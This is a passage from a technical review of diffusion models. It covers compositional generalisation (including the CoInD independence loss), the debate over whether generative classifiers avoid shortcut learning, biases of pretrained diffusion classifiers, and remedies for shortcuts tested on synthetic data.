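Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about the images:

p(image | colour, digit) ∝ p(image | colour) × p(image | digit) / p(image)

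A diffusion model works with scores. The score s is the gradient of the log probability, the direction in which to change the pixels to make the image more probable, and the network's noise prediction provides an estimate of it. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

s(colour, digit) = s(colour) + s(digit) − s(no request).

Composed sampling uses the right-hand side and direct sampling the left. If the network satisfies the condition, both give the same images.

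Gaudi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits in ten colours, numbered 0 to 9, with three training sets:

- The *uniform* set contains all 100 pairs equally often.
- The *non-uniform* set also contains all 100 pairs, but half the images of a digit show it in its two favoured colours.
- The *diagonal partial* set contains digit d only in colours d and d + 1, and digit 9 only in colour 9, which leaves 19 of the 100 pairs.

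An oracle classifier checked whether both the digit and the colour matched the request. A random combination would match 1% of the time. For the partial set, the researchers scored only the 81 missing pairs.

| Training set | Direct sampling | Composed sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| Non-uniform | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Diagonal partial | 33.14% | 7.40% |

Composed sampling scores low on the partial set because of what the network learns about single factors. Suppose we request a 4 in colour 8. In the training images, every 4 is in colour 4 or 5, and every digit in colour 8 is a 7 or an 8. Even if the network perfectly learns the distribution of 4s and the distribution of images in colour 8, the two have no images in common, so multiplying their probabilities does not produce a 4 in colour 8.

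This explanation does not apply to the uniform set, where the single-factor distributions in training are the right ones. Gaudi and colleagues emphasise that standard models violate independence even there, but for coloured digits the loss was less than two percentage points. This loss may come from imperfect training, or digit and colour may not be exactly independent in a noisy image because they occupy the same pixels. They also measured the violation directly as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sides of the first equation, which was 0.16 for the uniform set, 0.30 for the non-uniform set and 2.75 for the partial set. The usual form of this measure cannot exceed 1, so the numbers must be on another scale, and only their order is informative.

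CoInD adds the violation to the training loss:

loss = denoising loss + λ × ‖s(colour, digit) − s(colour) − s(digit) + s(no request)‖²

At every step, the program runs the network on the same noisy image with both values, with each value alone and with neither, and penalises the difference. If there are more than two factors, it picks two at random. The weight on this new term, λ, needs careful tuning because the denoising loss pulls the single-factor predictions towards the skewed training distribution, while the new term pulls them away from it. If λ is very large, the network satisfies the condition by ignoring the requested values.

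An example with points in a plane shows how the condition can supply a missing combination. Two factors set the horizontal and vertical position, each at −1 or +1, and the training set has clusters at (−1, −1), (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Composed sampling with an ordinary model puts the fourth cluster between the second and third. If the scores obey the condition for all four combinations, the fourth cluster's centre must be

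(+1, −1) + (−1, +1) − (−1, −1) = (+1, +1).

The same reasoning shows how small the training set can be. If every score is the sum of a part for the digit and a part for the colour, ten digits and ten colours give 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 independent unknowns. The 19 pairs of the partial set are just enough to determine them, whereas a fully diagonal set has only 10 pairs. But the 19 pairs form a chain, so working out the score for digit 0 in colour 9 means adding and subtracting the scores of 17 training pairs, each with its own error. If the 19 pairs were instead digit 0 in every colour and every digit in colour 0, the score for any unseen combination could be worked out from just three of them.

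Gaudi and colleagues used a set of this second kind for Shapes3D, which they call *orthogonal partial* support. By their definition, at most one factor at a time departs from its base value. For the six factors of Shapes3D, this would leave 52 of the 480,000 combinations. They took the actual images from an existing split by Schott and colleagues, which is probably much larger, since a model could hardly learn the task from 52 images. On the missing combinations, they report these scores:

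| Training set | Sampling | Standard | CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 19 of 100 pairs | direct | 33.14% | 68.82% |
| Coloured digits, 19 of 100 pairs | composed | 7.40% | 52.38% |
| Shapes3D, orthogonal partial | direct | 95.88% | 99.57% |
| Shapes3D, orthogonal partial | composed | 51.56% | 91.10% |

The added loss clearly helps, but about a third of the directly requested digits are still wrong. In composed sampling, some missing pairs scored over 90% and others almost 0%. Colours 4, 5 and 6 worked with every digit, while colours 2 and 3 failed completely with several. Chain length cannot fully explain these differences, because colour 3 is as close to the middle as colour 6. The program computes the added loss only for training combinations, so nothing directly enforces the condition on the missing ones.

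Results on faces vary widely. When the training set lacked smiling men, direct requests for them succeeded 2.51% of the time with the standard model and 8.63% with CoInD. In *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) left out blonde women instead, and the success rate was 41.33% with the standard model and 85.43% with CoInD. One possible reason for the difference between the two cases is that a smile occupies a small part of the picture and hair a large one. The hair-colour classifiers they trained on CoInD's images had a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 55.8% for those trained on the standard model's images, but a lower overall accuracy (84.1% compared with 90.0%).

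CoInD requires labels for every factor and assumes that the factors are independent outside the training set. If some combinations are missing because they are impossible, enforcing independence would teach the model to generate them.

### Rules between factors

Han and colleagues' unconditional models almost always followed the coarse rule that the sun and the shadow are on opposite sides of the pole, but were less accurate about the exact rule:

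shadow length / pole height = sun's distance from the pole / sun's height above the pole

Three other tasks had exact rules relating the heights of two rectangles, the sizes of two touching circles (a ratio of √2) and the sizes of two squares (a ratio of 1.5). To measure how well the generated images followed each rule, the researchers fitted a straight line to the two related quantities and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line explains. R² was lower for the generated images than for the training images, where it was close to 1, so measurement error does not account for the difference.

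They tried to improve the results with classifier guidance. They trained a classifier to distinguish pictures that follow the exact rule from those that follow only the coarse one, and used its gradient to steer each denoising step. They also tried generating pictures without guidance and discarding those that a classifier rejected.

| Task | R², no guidance | R², guidance | R², filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
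| Sun and shadow | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two rectangles | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Two circles | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Two squares | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Guidance helped only a little because the classifiers were right just 60% to 80% of the time on new pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Guidance also requires someone to know the rule already, which is rare for photographs.

Han and colleagues also count the pictures that follow the rule to within 1%, and find only 10 among roughly 1,400 usable pictures of the sun and shadow. This is a harsh test for 32 × 32 pixel images, where 1% of a pole's height is about a tenth of a pixel. R² is a fairer measure, and by that measure the models learned most of the relationship. Transformers, larger training sets and higher resolution did not change the overall pattern.

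The researchers blame the training objective. They prove that a two-layer network trained to remove noise keeps a constant error when the sizes of two patches of an image must add up to 1. But the network in the proof processes each patch separately, so it cannot use one patch to correct the other, whatever its objective. The denoising loss is lowest for the true distribution, in which every image obeys the rule. The theorem therefore shows a limit of that architecture. The U-Nets in the experiments can compare distant parts of an image, so their errors need another explanation, such as how little the loss improves when a network gets the last fraction of a pixel right.

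### Why the findings disagree

Okawa and colleagues describe their result as perfect generalisation to new combinations, while Gaudi and colleagues write that such successes come about "by accident rather than design". Their experiments differ in several ways:

| Study | Training combinations | Missing combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Okawa and colleagues, first set | 4 of 8, three of them one step from the base | all learned by about epoch 40 |
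| Okawa and colleagues, second set | 4 of 8, "small" only on blue triangles | small circles drawn as triangles |
| Gaudi and colleagues, digits | 19 of 100, in a chain | 33% right |
| Gaudi and colleagues, Shapes3D | one factor at a time departs from the base | 96% right |

The choice of training combinations seems to matter most. Okawa and colleagues' two training sets are equally large, so the number of combinations alone cannot explain their different results. Gaudi and colleagues assume that every training combination has a neighbour in the training set that differs in only one factor. The first set meets this condition, but the second does not because it includes no neighbour of the small blue triangles. The condition is not sufficient, however, since the chain of 19 digit–colour pairs also meets it.

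In principle, the second set contains enough information to draw a small red circle, because a model could start with the small blue triangle and undo the changes from circle to triangle and from red to blue. Training on this set with the CoInD loss would test whether the standard model fails because it does not combine the changes in this way.

Two studies from 2026 varied the number of combinations systematically. In one of them, *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used 10 × 10 grids and removed up to eight diagonals, leaving between 20 and 100 pairs, while keeping the total number of images about the same. The more pairs they removed, the worse the models did on the missing ones. Giving a sphere and a cube a new pair of colours was easiest, drawing a known number of spheres in a new colour was harder, and placing a sphere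 of a new colour at a known angle to another was hardest. They suggest that earlier studies were more successful because those studies used single objects with continuous values, such as exact shades of colour, which provide many more combinations than the named classes alone would.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that many combinations with few images each worked better than few combinations with many images each. This agrees with the earlier results of Zhao and colleagues on GANs and VAEs.

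How a request is encoded also affects the result, at least when the request contains a new value. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. The models drew unseen sizes within this range correctly 96.8% of the time, but beyond it they succeeded only up to a radius of 24 and failed from 27. They drew sizes outside the range correctly 51.5% of the time when the network received the radius through a simple linear layer, but only 7.1% of the time when it received a sinusoidal code, a standard way of encoding positions in transformers. Varying the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference. A request for a new colour–shape pair is easier in this respect because the network has already seen both values.

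Too little training does not explain the low scores on coloured digits. Okawa and colleagues' model had processed about 200,000 images by epoch 40, and Gaudi and colleagues' 50,000 updates cover more images than that at any batch size above four. Longer training does, however, affect conditional and unconditional models differently. On coloured dSprites, unconditional models stopped producing new combinations as training continued, whereas Okawa and colleagues' conditional model produced the new combinations requested of it only after it could produce those in its training data. This difference is expected because the denoising loss discourages new combinations only in the unconditional model.

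The scores are not directly comparable either. Choosing values at random would satisfy one request in eight when there are three two-valued factors, but only one in a hundred when there are ten digits and ten colours. A score of 96% on six factors means each factor is right more than 99% of the time, if errors are independent. A score of 33% on two factors could mean that each is right 58% of the time, or that the colour is always right and the digit is right a third of the time. The second case would suggest the model follows one input and neglects the other, so separate scores for each factor would be more informative.

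None of these differences explains how a network combines factors when it succeeds. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, offers one mechanism for rendered scenes with several objects. Only some models could draw more objects than any training image contained. In those models, the score at each pixel depended on only a few nearby pixels and a few of the requested values, so the model drew each object almost independently of the rest. Forcing a failing model to work this way made it succeed, which is stronger evidence for this mechanism than the correlation alone. The mechanism suits factors that belong to different places in the image, but it is less clear how it would separate a digit's colour from its shape, because every pixel of the digit depends on both.

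## Using a generative model as a classifier

A conditional model turns a requested label into an image. It can also classify an existing image, if we check under which label the model gives that image the highest probability. A model used this way is a generative classifier. Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they learn p(y | x), the probability of label y given input x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), how inputs look for each label, and applies Bayes' rule:

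p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

The term p(x) is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the largest p(x | y) × p(y).

Researchers disagree about whether using a generative model as a classifier protects against shortcuts. Bayes' rule gives no reason to expect it to, because a generative and a discriminative classifier that both learned the training distribution perfectly would give the same answers. A shortcut factor that agrees with the label 90% of the time, independently of everything else, would multiply the odds of the label it indicates by nine in both classifiers. Any difference between them must come from the errors each makes after limited training on limited data.

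If the training set is diagonal, a perfect generative model would assign a small blue triangle zero probability under all three labels, so the rule could not choose between them. A real model assigns it tiny probabilities, and the predicted label depends on which mismatch lowers the probability least. The experiments in this dispute therefore use partial correlations.

### Denoising errors and word probabilities

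A diffusion model does not output p(x | y) directly. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, estimate it from how well the network removes noise:

log p(x | y) ≈ constant − average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, y)‖²

Here ε is random noise, x_t is the image with that noise added at strength t, and ε_θ(x_t, y) is the network's estimate of the noise given the label y. A lower error means a higher likelihood. The main paper in favour of generative classifiers, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025), omits the minus sign from the formula, but its procedure correctly picks the label with the lowest error.

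The program adds noise to the image, runs the network on the result once for each label, and records the squared errors. It repeats this with new noise and compares each label's average error. It must use the same noise for every label, because the error varies much more between noise samples than between labels. Suppose two labels have errors of 0.130 and 0.128 with one noise sample, and 0.210 and 0.208 with another. The second label's error is lower by 0.002 both times, but comparing errors across different noise samples would hide this.

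The method is slow. With 100 noise samples and two labels, classifying one image takes 200 runs of the network, while an ordinary classifier needs one. Classifying an ImageNet image into one of 1,000 classes with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, took about 1,000 seconds, even though the program dropped unlikely classes early.

For text, a language model can calculate the likelihood exactly. It reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it. Li and colleagues replace the token that normally marks the start of a text with a token for the label, so that

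log p(x | y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens, y).

To classify a text, the program runs the model once per label, with that label's token in front of the text, and picks the label that makes the text most probable.

### The case for generative classifiers

Li and colleagues argue that generative training avoids gradient starvation because a model of the whole input still has more to learn after a shortcut fits most of the labels. The model must eventually learn the core factor too, and can then weight each factor by how consistently it occurs with the label.

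They tested the idea on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA, which appeared earlier. Camelyon17 contains tissue images, and its test images come from a hospital that was not in the training set. FMoW contains satellite images, with test images from later years. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with the label. The image classifiers were ResNets and the generative models were diffusion models. The researchers tuned all of them without group labels. In the table, the harder test is worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon17, where it is accuracy at the new hospital.

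| Benchmark | Ordinary test, discriminative | Ordinary test, generative | Harder test, discriminative | Harder test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier does better on all five harder tests, but the size of its lead depends on the comparison. The Waterbirds baseline is weak because the researchers trained it from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50s reached 74.9% worst-group accuracy with ordinary training. The diffusion model, however, worked on images compressed by a pretrained encoder. With a simple encoder fitted only to Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell to 61.7%, still far above the baseline's 32.2%. On the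 two other benchmarks where the researchers tried this, the simple encoder did slightly better than the pretrained one.

Model size does not seem to explain the results. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet had 26 million, but larger ResNets were no better on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, the discriminative model was larger than the generative one.

Li and colleagues tested their explanation by measuring the size of each example's gradient on CivilComments. In the discriminative model, the gradients of majority examples quickly vanished, while those of minority examples started high and then decayed. In the generative model, both groups had similar gradients throughout, and these grew slightly. This result confirms that the generative model's training signal lasts, but it does not show that the signal concerns the core factor. A generative model can always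 raise the probability of a text further by predicting its words better, so its gradient would stay large even if it had nothing left to learn about toxicity.

The generative models could classify images long before they could generate good ones. On CelebA, an early version of the diffusion model reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, while its images still had obvious flaws. As training continued, a fixed starting noise with the label "blond" began to produce a blond man, a rare combination in the training data. The model apparently associated hair colour less strongly with gender by then, but generating this combination does not prove that the classifier relies on hair colour rather than gender.

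### Linear classifiers on Gaussian data

Li and colleagues also compared two linear classifiers on numeric data. The label y is −1 or +1, and each example has 1,026 numbers:

- The core factor is Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- The shortcut factor is yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest, where B sets its size.
- The other 1,024 numbers are Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.36.

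The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which models each class as a Gaussian and assumes both have the same shape. The discriminative classifier is unregularised logistic regression. With σ at 0.15, the two were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but LDA was much better on the minority examples, where the factors disagree. LDA gave the shortcut factor almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. When the researchers raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both tests.

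The value of σ matters so much because it determines how much the core factor contributes to LDA's score. If we ignore the noise and assume unlimited data, LDA weights each factor by its class mean divided by its variance within a class. The core factor has mean 1 and variance σ², so it typically adds 1/σ² to the score of the correct label. The shortcut factor has mean 0.8B and variance 0.36B², so its weight is 2.2/B. Since its value is B or −B, it adds or subtracts 2.2, however large B is.

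| σ | Core factor's contribution | Shortcut's contribution in LDA | Shortcut's contribution in the optimal classifier | LDA's minority accuracy | Optimal classifier's minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 44.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 63% | 84% |

At a σ of 0.15, the core factor has twenty times the influence of the shortcut factor. At 0.6 the two are nearly equal, and LDA gives the shortcut twice the influence it should have, because LDA treats the shortcut as Gaussian although the shortcut takes only two values. Both factors are Gaussian in Hermann and colleagues' generator, so LDA could serve as the optimal classifier there. Logistic regression makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, so with enough data it finds the right weights for the shortcut whether the shortcut is Gaussian or two-valued.

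With little data, logistic regression has a different weakness. It can use the noise to memorise the exceptions and keep relying on the shortcut for everything else, as in Puli and colleagues' margin argument. Li and colleagues tested this by training on 32 examples while varying B and the variance of the noise. When the noise was weak, logistic regression did better than LDA on both ordinary test data and the minority. When the noise was strong, LDA did better on both. In between, logistic regression did better on ordinary test data and LDA on the minority. They conclude that neither kind of classifier is better in general.

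### The case against

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, object that this comparison changes the fitting method as well as the type of model. LDA's solution has an exact formula, while logistic regression is fitted step by step. They therefore trained two neural networks of nearly equal size with the same optimiser. The discriminative network had 17,410 parameters. The generative network had 18,440 and was a MADE, which predicts each number in an example from the label and the numbers before it. The data again contained a core factor, a shortcut factor that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and noise.

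The MADE did worse than the discriminative network at every training set size, overall and in the worst group. As the researchers increased the noise from 2 numbers to 64, the MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's fell only slightly. Making the core factor more reliable helped the discriminative network but hardly changed the MADE. A pair of small transformers gave similar results. Kasa and colleagues explain that a generative classifier has to model the shortcut as part of how each class looks, so it assigns low probability to examples without the usual shortcut and misclassifies them.

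That explanation is incomplete. Any accurate model assigns a low probability to an example with conflicting factors under its true label, but a classifier gets the example wrong only if it is more probable under the other label. A correct model would treat the shortcut as nine-to-one evidence for the label it usually accompanies, just as an optimal discriminative classifier does.

However, the MADE could not model these data correctly. Given the label, the shortcut factor has two peaks, a large one on the usual side and a small one on the other. The MADE describes every number by a single bell curve, so, like LDA, it gives too much weight to the shortcut. The generative transformer has the same limitation. The two networks in each pair were therefore matched in size but not in ability to fit the data.

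The collapse with 64 noise numbers probably happened because the MADE fitted the noise badly. The single bell curve does not explain it, since a classifier that estimated only the mean and variance of each number for each label should easily work well with a thousand examples. Generative classifiers run this risk because they have to model everything in the input, but it is a different failure from relying on a shortcut.

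### Restyled reviews and online comments

Language models can represent two peaks, so this limitation does not apply to the results on text. Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite short film reviews in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English without changing the sentiment. In the most skewed training set, 90% of positive reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean style. They compared GPT-2, used as a generative classifier, with BERT, a discriminative one. GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was near zero, and BERT's was about 27%. GPT-2 was worse at every strength of correlation, and the gap widened as the correlation grew.

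Both models relied heavily on style, since their worst-group accuracy was below the 50% that guessing would give. The researchers also report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both, which is puzzling. If the test reviews were spread evenly over the four combinations of sentiment and style, a worst-group accuracy of zero would limit overall accuracy to 75%. The 90% was probably measured on reviews that still had the correlation between sentiment and style.

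One possible reason for GPT-2's difficulty is that a generative classifier adds up evidence from every word. A perfect model would count the style only once. After a few words of slang, it would give further slang the same probability under either label, so the odds would not change. But if an imperfect model makes each slang word 1.1 times as probable under "positive" as under "negative", 40 such words multiply the odds by 45 instead of the correct 9. A discriminative classifier does not add up evidence in this way, and training corrects it directly whenever it gives the wrong label. Nobody has checked whether this explains GPT-2's difficulty, but the probabilities of individual words would show it.

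Both groups of researchers trained transformers on CivilComments with the label in different positions. The model is a generative classifier when the label comes first. If the label comes last, the model learns to predict the same text and then predicts the label from it, as a discriminative classifier does, so it classifies in a single pass. Kasa and colleagues call this variant pseudo-generative. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

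| What the model learns to predict | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues, 120 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The label only | 91.4%, 35.7% | 91.9%, 42.2% |
| The text, then the label | 91.7%, 35.4% | 92.1%, 54.0% |
| The text, given the label | 79.8%, 61.4% | 90.0%, 36.7% |

Li and colleagues found that putting the label first raised worst-group accuracy by 26 percentage points and putting it last made no difference, whereas Kasa and colleagues found that putting it first hurt and putting it last helped. Li and colleagues used the same architecture and number of parameters in all three rows. Kasa and colleagues used BERT as their label-only model, which differs from GPT-2 in more than its objective, but that cannot explain the reversal between the two lower rows. They also report a single random seed for their text models.

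Part of the conflict may come from how readily each classifier labels a comment toxic. About 89% of the comments are not toxic. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model had an average accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of zero, which is what a model gets by labeling every comment "not toxic", so its zero is little evidence about shortcuts. Li and colleagues' generative classifier has a lower average accuracy than labeling every comment "not toxic" would give. By their description, it compares only p(x | y) and omits p(y), which would multiply the odds of "not toxic" by nearly eight. Omitting p(y) makes the classifier label more comments toxic. If the worst group consists of toxic comments, this alone raises that group's accuracy and lowers the average.

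This cannot be the whole explanation, because Kasa and colleagues also describe treating the labels as equally common. But comparing the models at thresholds that make them label the same share of examples "toxic" would remove the problem.

Model size also matters. In Kasa and colleagues' experiment, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 16 points below BERT's at 30 million parameters and 5.5 points below at 120 million, though the gap was 12 points when both models were pretrained. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, compared the two approaches on nine text datasets without a planted shortcut. With one layer, only the discriminative model improved as the training set grew. With twelve layers, generative models were better when data were scarce, but their advantage shrank as data increased. This resembles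 a classic result for simple linear models, in which generative classifiers learn faster but end up with a higher error.

### What would settle the dispute

The numeric experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Core factor | very reliable where LDA wins | several levels of reliability |
| Noise | 1,024 numbers | 2 to 64 numbers |
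| Generative classifier | LDA, solved exactly | MADE, trained by gradient descent |
| Discriminative baseline | logistic regression, no regularisation | network with early stopping |
| Further evidence | four image benchmarks, one of text | text only |

The baseline deserves more attention. Logistic regression trained to the end can use 1,024 noise numbers to memorise the exceptions. A network that stops early and has only a few noise numbers has much less opportunity to do so. Each design therefore disadvantages one classifier, the discriminative one through plentiful noise and no regularisation, and the generative one through a poorly fitting density model.

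A decisive experiment would use one data generator and change these settings one at a time. The generative models would be LDA fitted exactly, the same Gaussian model fitted by gradient descent, and two MADEs, one with a single bell curve per number and one with two. The discriminative models would be logistic regression and a neural network, each trained with and without early stopping. All would train on the same examples, with σ from 0.15 to 0.6 and between 2 and 1,024 noise numbers. The optimal classifier for these data is known, so the experimenter could report each model's shortcut bias as well as its accuracy.

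If Kasa and colleagues are right about the estimator, LDA should lose much of its advantage when it is fitted by gradient descent. If the single bell curve causes the MADE to rely on the shortcut, adding a second one should bring the model close to the optimum, at least when there is little noise. If generative training itself protects against shortcuts, the generative models should have a lower shortcut bias than discriminative models, even those trained with early stopping.

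For text, the restyled reviews are a better test than CivilComments, because the experimenter can make the labels equally common and the groups equally large. The experimenter would train one transformer architecture with the label first, with the label last and on the label alone, using several random seeds for each. Coloured digits would allow the same comparison for images, with a diffusion model and a classifier built from the same network.

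### Biases of pretrained diffusion classifiers

Large text-to-image models can classify pictures without further training, using prompts such as "a photo of a cat" as labels. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tried this on the hybrid images, which have the shape of one object and the texture of another. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 99% matched the shape for Google's diffusion model Imagen and 93% for Stable Diffusion, about the same as for people.

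Some of this may come from the noise rather than from generative modelling. Noise hides fine texture more than it hides outlines. When Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise that diffusion models use, its share of shape choices rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images. The models being compared also had very different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

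In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (July 2026), Fathi, Ayar and colleagues reported that diffusion classifiers have their own shortcuts. They compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions and uses the same text encoder. In one test, a picture might show an orange carrot next to a purple eggplant, and the models had to choose between captions such as "an orange carrot and another object" and "a purple carrot and another object". Stable Diffusion chose the carrot's true colour in 21% of cases and the other object's colour in 64%.

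The mistake arises because the model associates objects with their typical attributes. If "carrot" already implies orange, the word "orange" adds nothing, while "purple" helps account for the eggplant and so lowers the total error. When the researchers used fruit in unnatural colours, the model chose the right colour 62% of the time and the wrong one 34%. On natural colours, OpenCLIP showed the same bias more strongly, with 11% right and 87% wrong. Fathi and colleagues state that the diffusion classifier was also more accurate for every other attribute they tested, but in their figures it identified 8% of materials correctly, against OpenCLIP's 26%.

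Stable Diffusion did worse than OpenCLIP on two other shortcuts. In scenes with several objects, it was 95% accurate at rejecting captions that misnamed the largest object, but only 59% accurate when the caption misnamed a smaller one. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 77%. When the researchers altered the background texture, Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell from 91% to 72% and OpenCLIP's from 98% to 90%. Fathi and colleagues attribute both results to the scoring rule, which sums the denoising error over the whole image, so a large object or background can outweigh a small object that the caption is about.

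Differences in training may explain the apparent conflict with the good results on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut. The diffusion model used there was trained on the two labels themselves, with examples of each kind of bird on both backgrounds. A model that has learned how often each kind of bird appears on each background can reconstruct a lake almost equally well under either label, so most of the reconstruction error from the background cancels out when the labels are compared. Stable Diffusion instead learned associations of unknown strength from internet captions.

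The choice of noise levels also affects the results. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) reports that no single weighting of noise levels suits every model and task, and that reweighting them helped Stable Diffusion 3 most on images unlike those it generates. For attributes such as colour, Fathi and colleagues used only the highest noise levels, which earlier work had recommended for accuracy. Their measurements show that the confusion between objects was also worst at those levels.

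Researchers could use Hermann and colleagues' pictures of a circle and a square to test whether the bias towards large areas also affects generative classifiers trained from scratch. If the summed error causes this bias, enlarging the circle should increase a diffusion classifier's shortcut bias, as it did for a ResNet-18. Dividing each object's error by its area before summing should then reduce it again.

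## Testing a remedy on synthetic data

A diagonal training set contains the same images and labels whether the experimenter wants the network to learn colour or shape, so a training method that receives nothing else cannot treat the two tasks differently. If it produces networks that classify by shape, it succeeds when shape is the intended factor and fails when colour is. A remedy for shortcut learning therefore has to use outside information about the core factor, or produce several networks that rely on different factors and let someone choose between them.

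A few exceptions to the correlation do not remove this limit. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the core factor, and they illustrate the problem with Colored MNIST. In the usual recipe, the digit is the core factor because it matches the label 75% of the time in both halves of the training data, while the colour matches 80% of the time in one half and 90% in the other. In a second version, colour is the core factor and matches 85% of the time in both halves, while the digit matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the halves are pooled, the two versions are statistically identical. In each, both digit and colour match the label in 63.75% of images, only the colour matches in 21.25%, only the digit in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

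Lin and colleagues built the second version and tried the same methods on both. The shortcut factor matched the label in only 10% of the test images.

| Method | Knows which half an image is from? | Test accuracy, digit is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
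| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), relies on the digit in both versions, so it looks like a good remedy when tested only on the usual one. Learning from Failure relies on colour in both. Only invariant risk minimisation does well on both versions, because the division into halves supplies the missing information. It looks for a factor whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

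### What each remedy adds

Some methods use group labels, which give the value of the shortcut factor for every training example. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the largest loss among the groups. A simpler option is to discard majority examples until the groups are equally large. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this raises the minority share, which in their theory slows the network's early learning of the shortcut. Neither option works on a diagonal training set, because its minority groups are empty.

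Other methods estimate which examples belong to the minority. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, gives more weight to the examples with high losses, and trains again. Learning from Failure also focuses on the examples that a network gets wrong after learning the shortcut. EIIL uses such a network to divide the training set into environments. According to *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, this division is best when the first network relies only on the shortcut factor, but that isn't guaranteed when the network uses a mixture of factors. EIIL failed on the second version of Colored MNIST because the first network mostly learned colour, which was the core factor, and EIIL then treated colour as the shortcut.

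Deep Feature Reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues used on Waterbirds and Dominoes, retrains a network's last layer on a small additional set of examples with groups of equal size. Ensemble methods instead use additional unlabelled images on which several networks must disagree. Generative classifiers add no information about the core factor, so they face the same limit.

A program that assembles images can also record where each pixel came from. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to penalise a network if its output for an object is sensitive to pixels outside that object. Such a record could direct a network to the photograph in MNIST-CIFAR, but it could not separate colour from shape in dSprites because both occupy the same pixels.

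Each method depends on an assumption that is hard to verify in photographs but easy to check when the experimenter knows every factor:

| Remedy | Main assumption | Check on controlled data |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | every group has enough examples to learn from, not just memorise | compare training and test accuracy in the smallest group |
| Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure | the network learns the shortcut first | compare its errors with the true minority at each stage of training |
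| EIIL | the first network relies only on the shortcut | measure its reliance on each factor |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | the network represents the core factor, even if it hardly uses it | train a new last layer and test it with the shortcut factor shuffled |
| Ensemble disagreement | networks that disagree use different factors | measure every member's unbiased accuracy for every factor |

LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model supports two of these assumptions under some conditions. The network does learn the shortcut first, but its answers don't come to follow the shortcut until the end of phase I. If Just Train Twice stops the first round of training before then, the errors may have little to do with the minority. It can also stop too late, after the network has learned or memorised the exceptions. For Deep Feature Reweighting, the simulations with a constant minority share are encouraging,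 because separate groups of units learned XOR and the shortcut, and a new last layer could give more weight to the XOR units. When the minority share shrinks towards zero, however, the network hardly learns XOR, so a new last layer would have little XOR signal to use.

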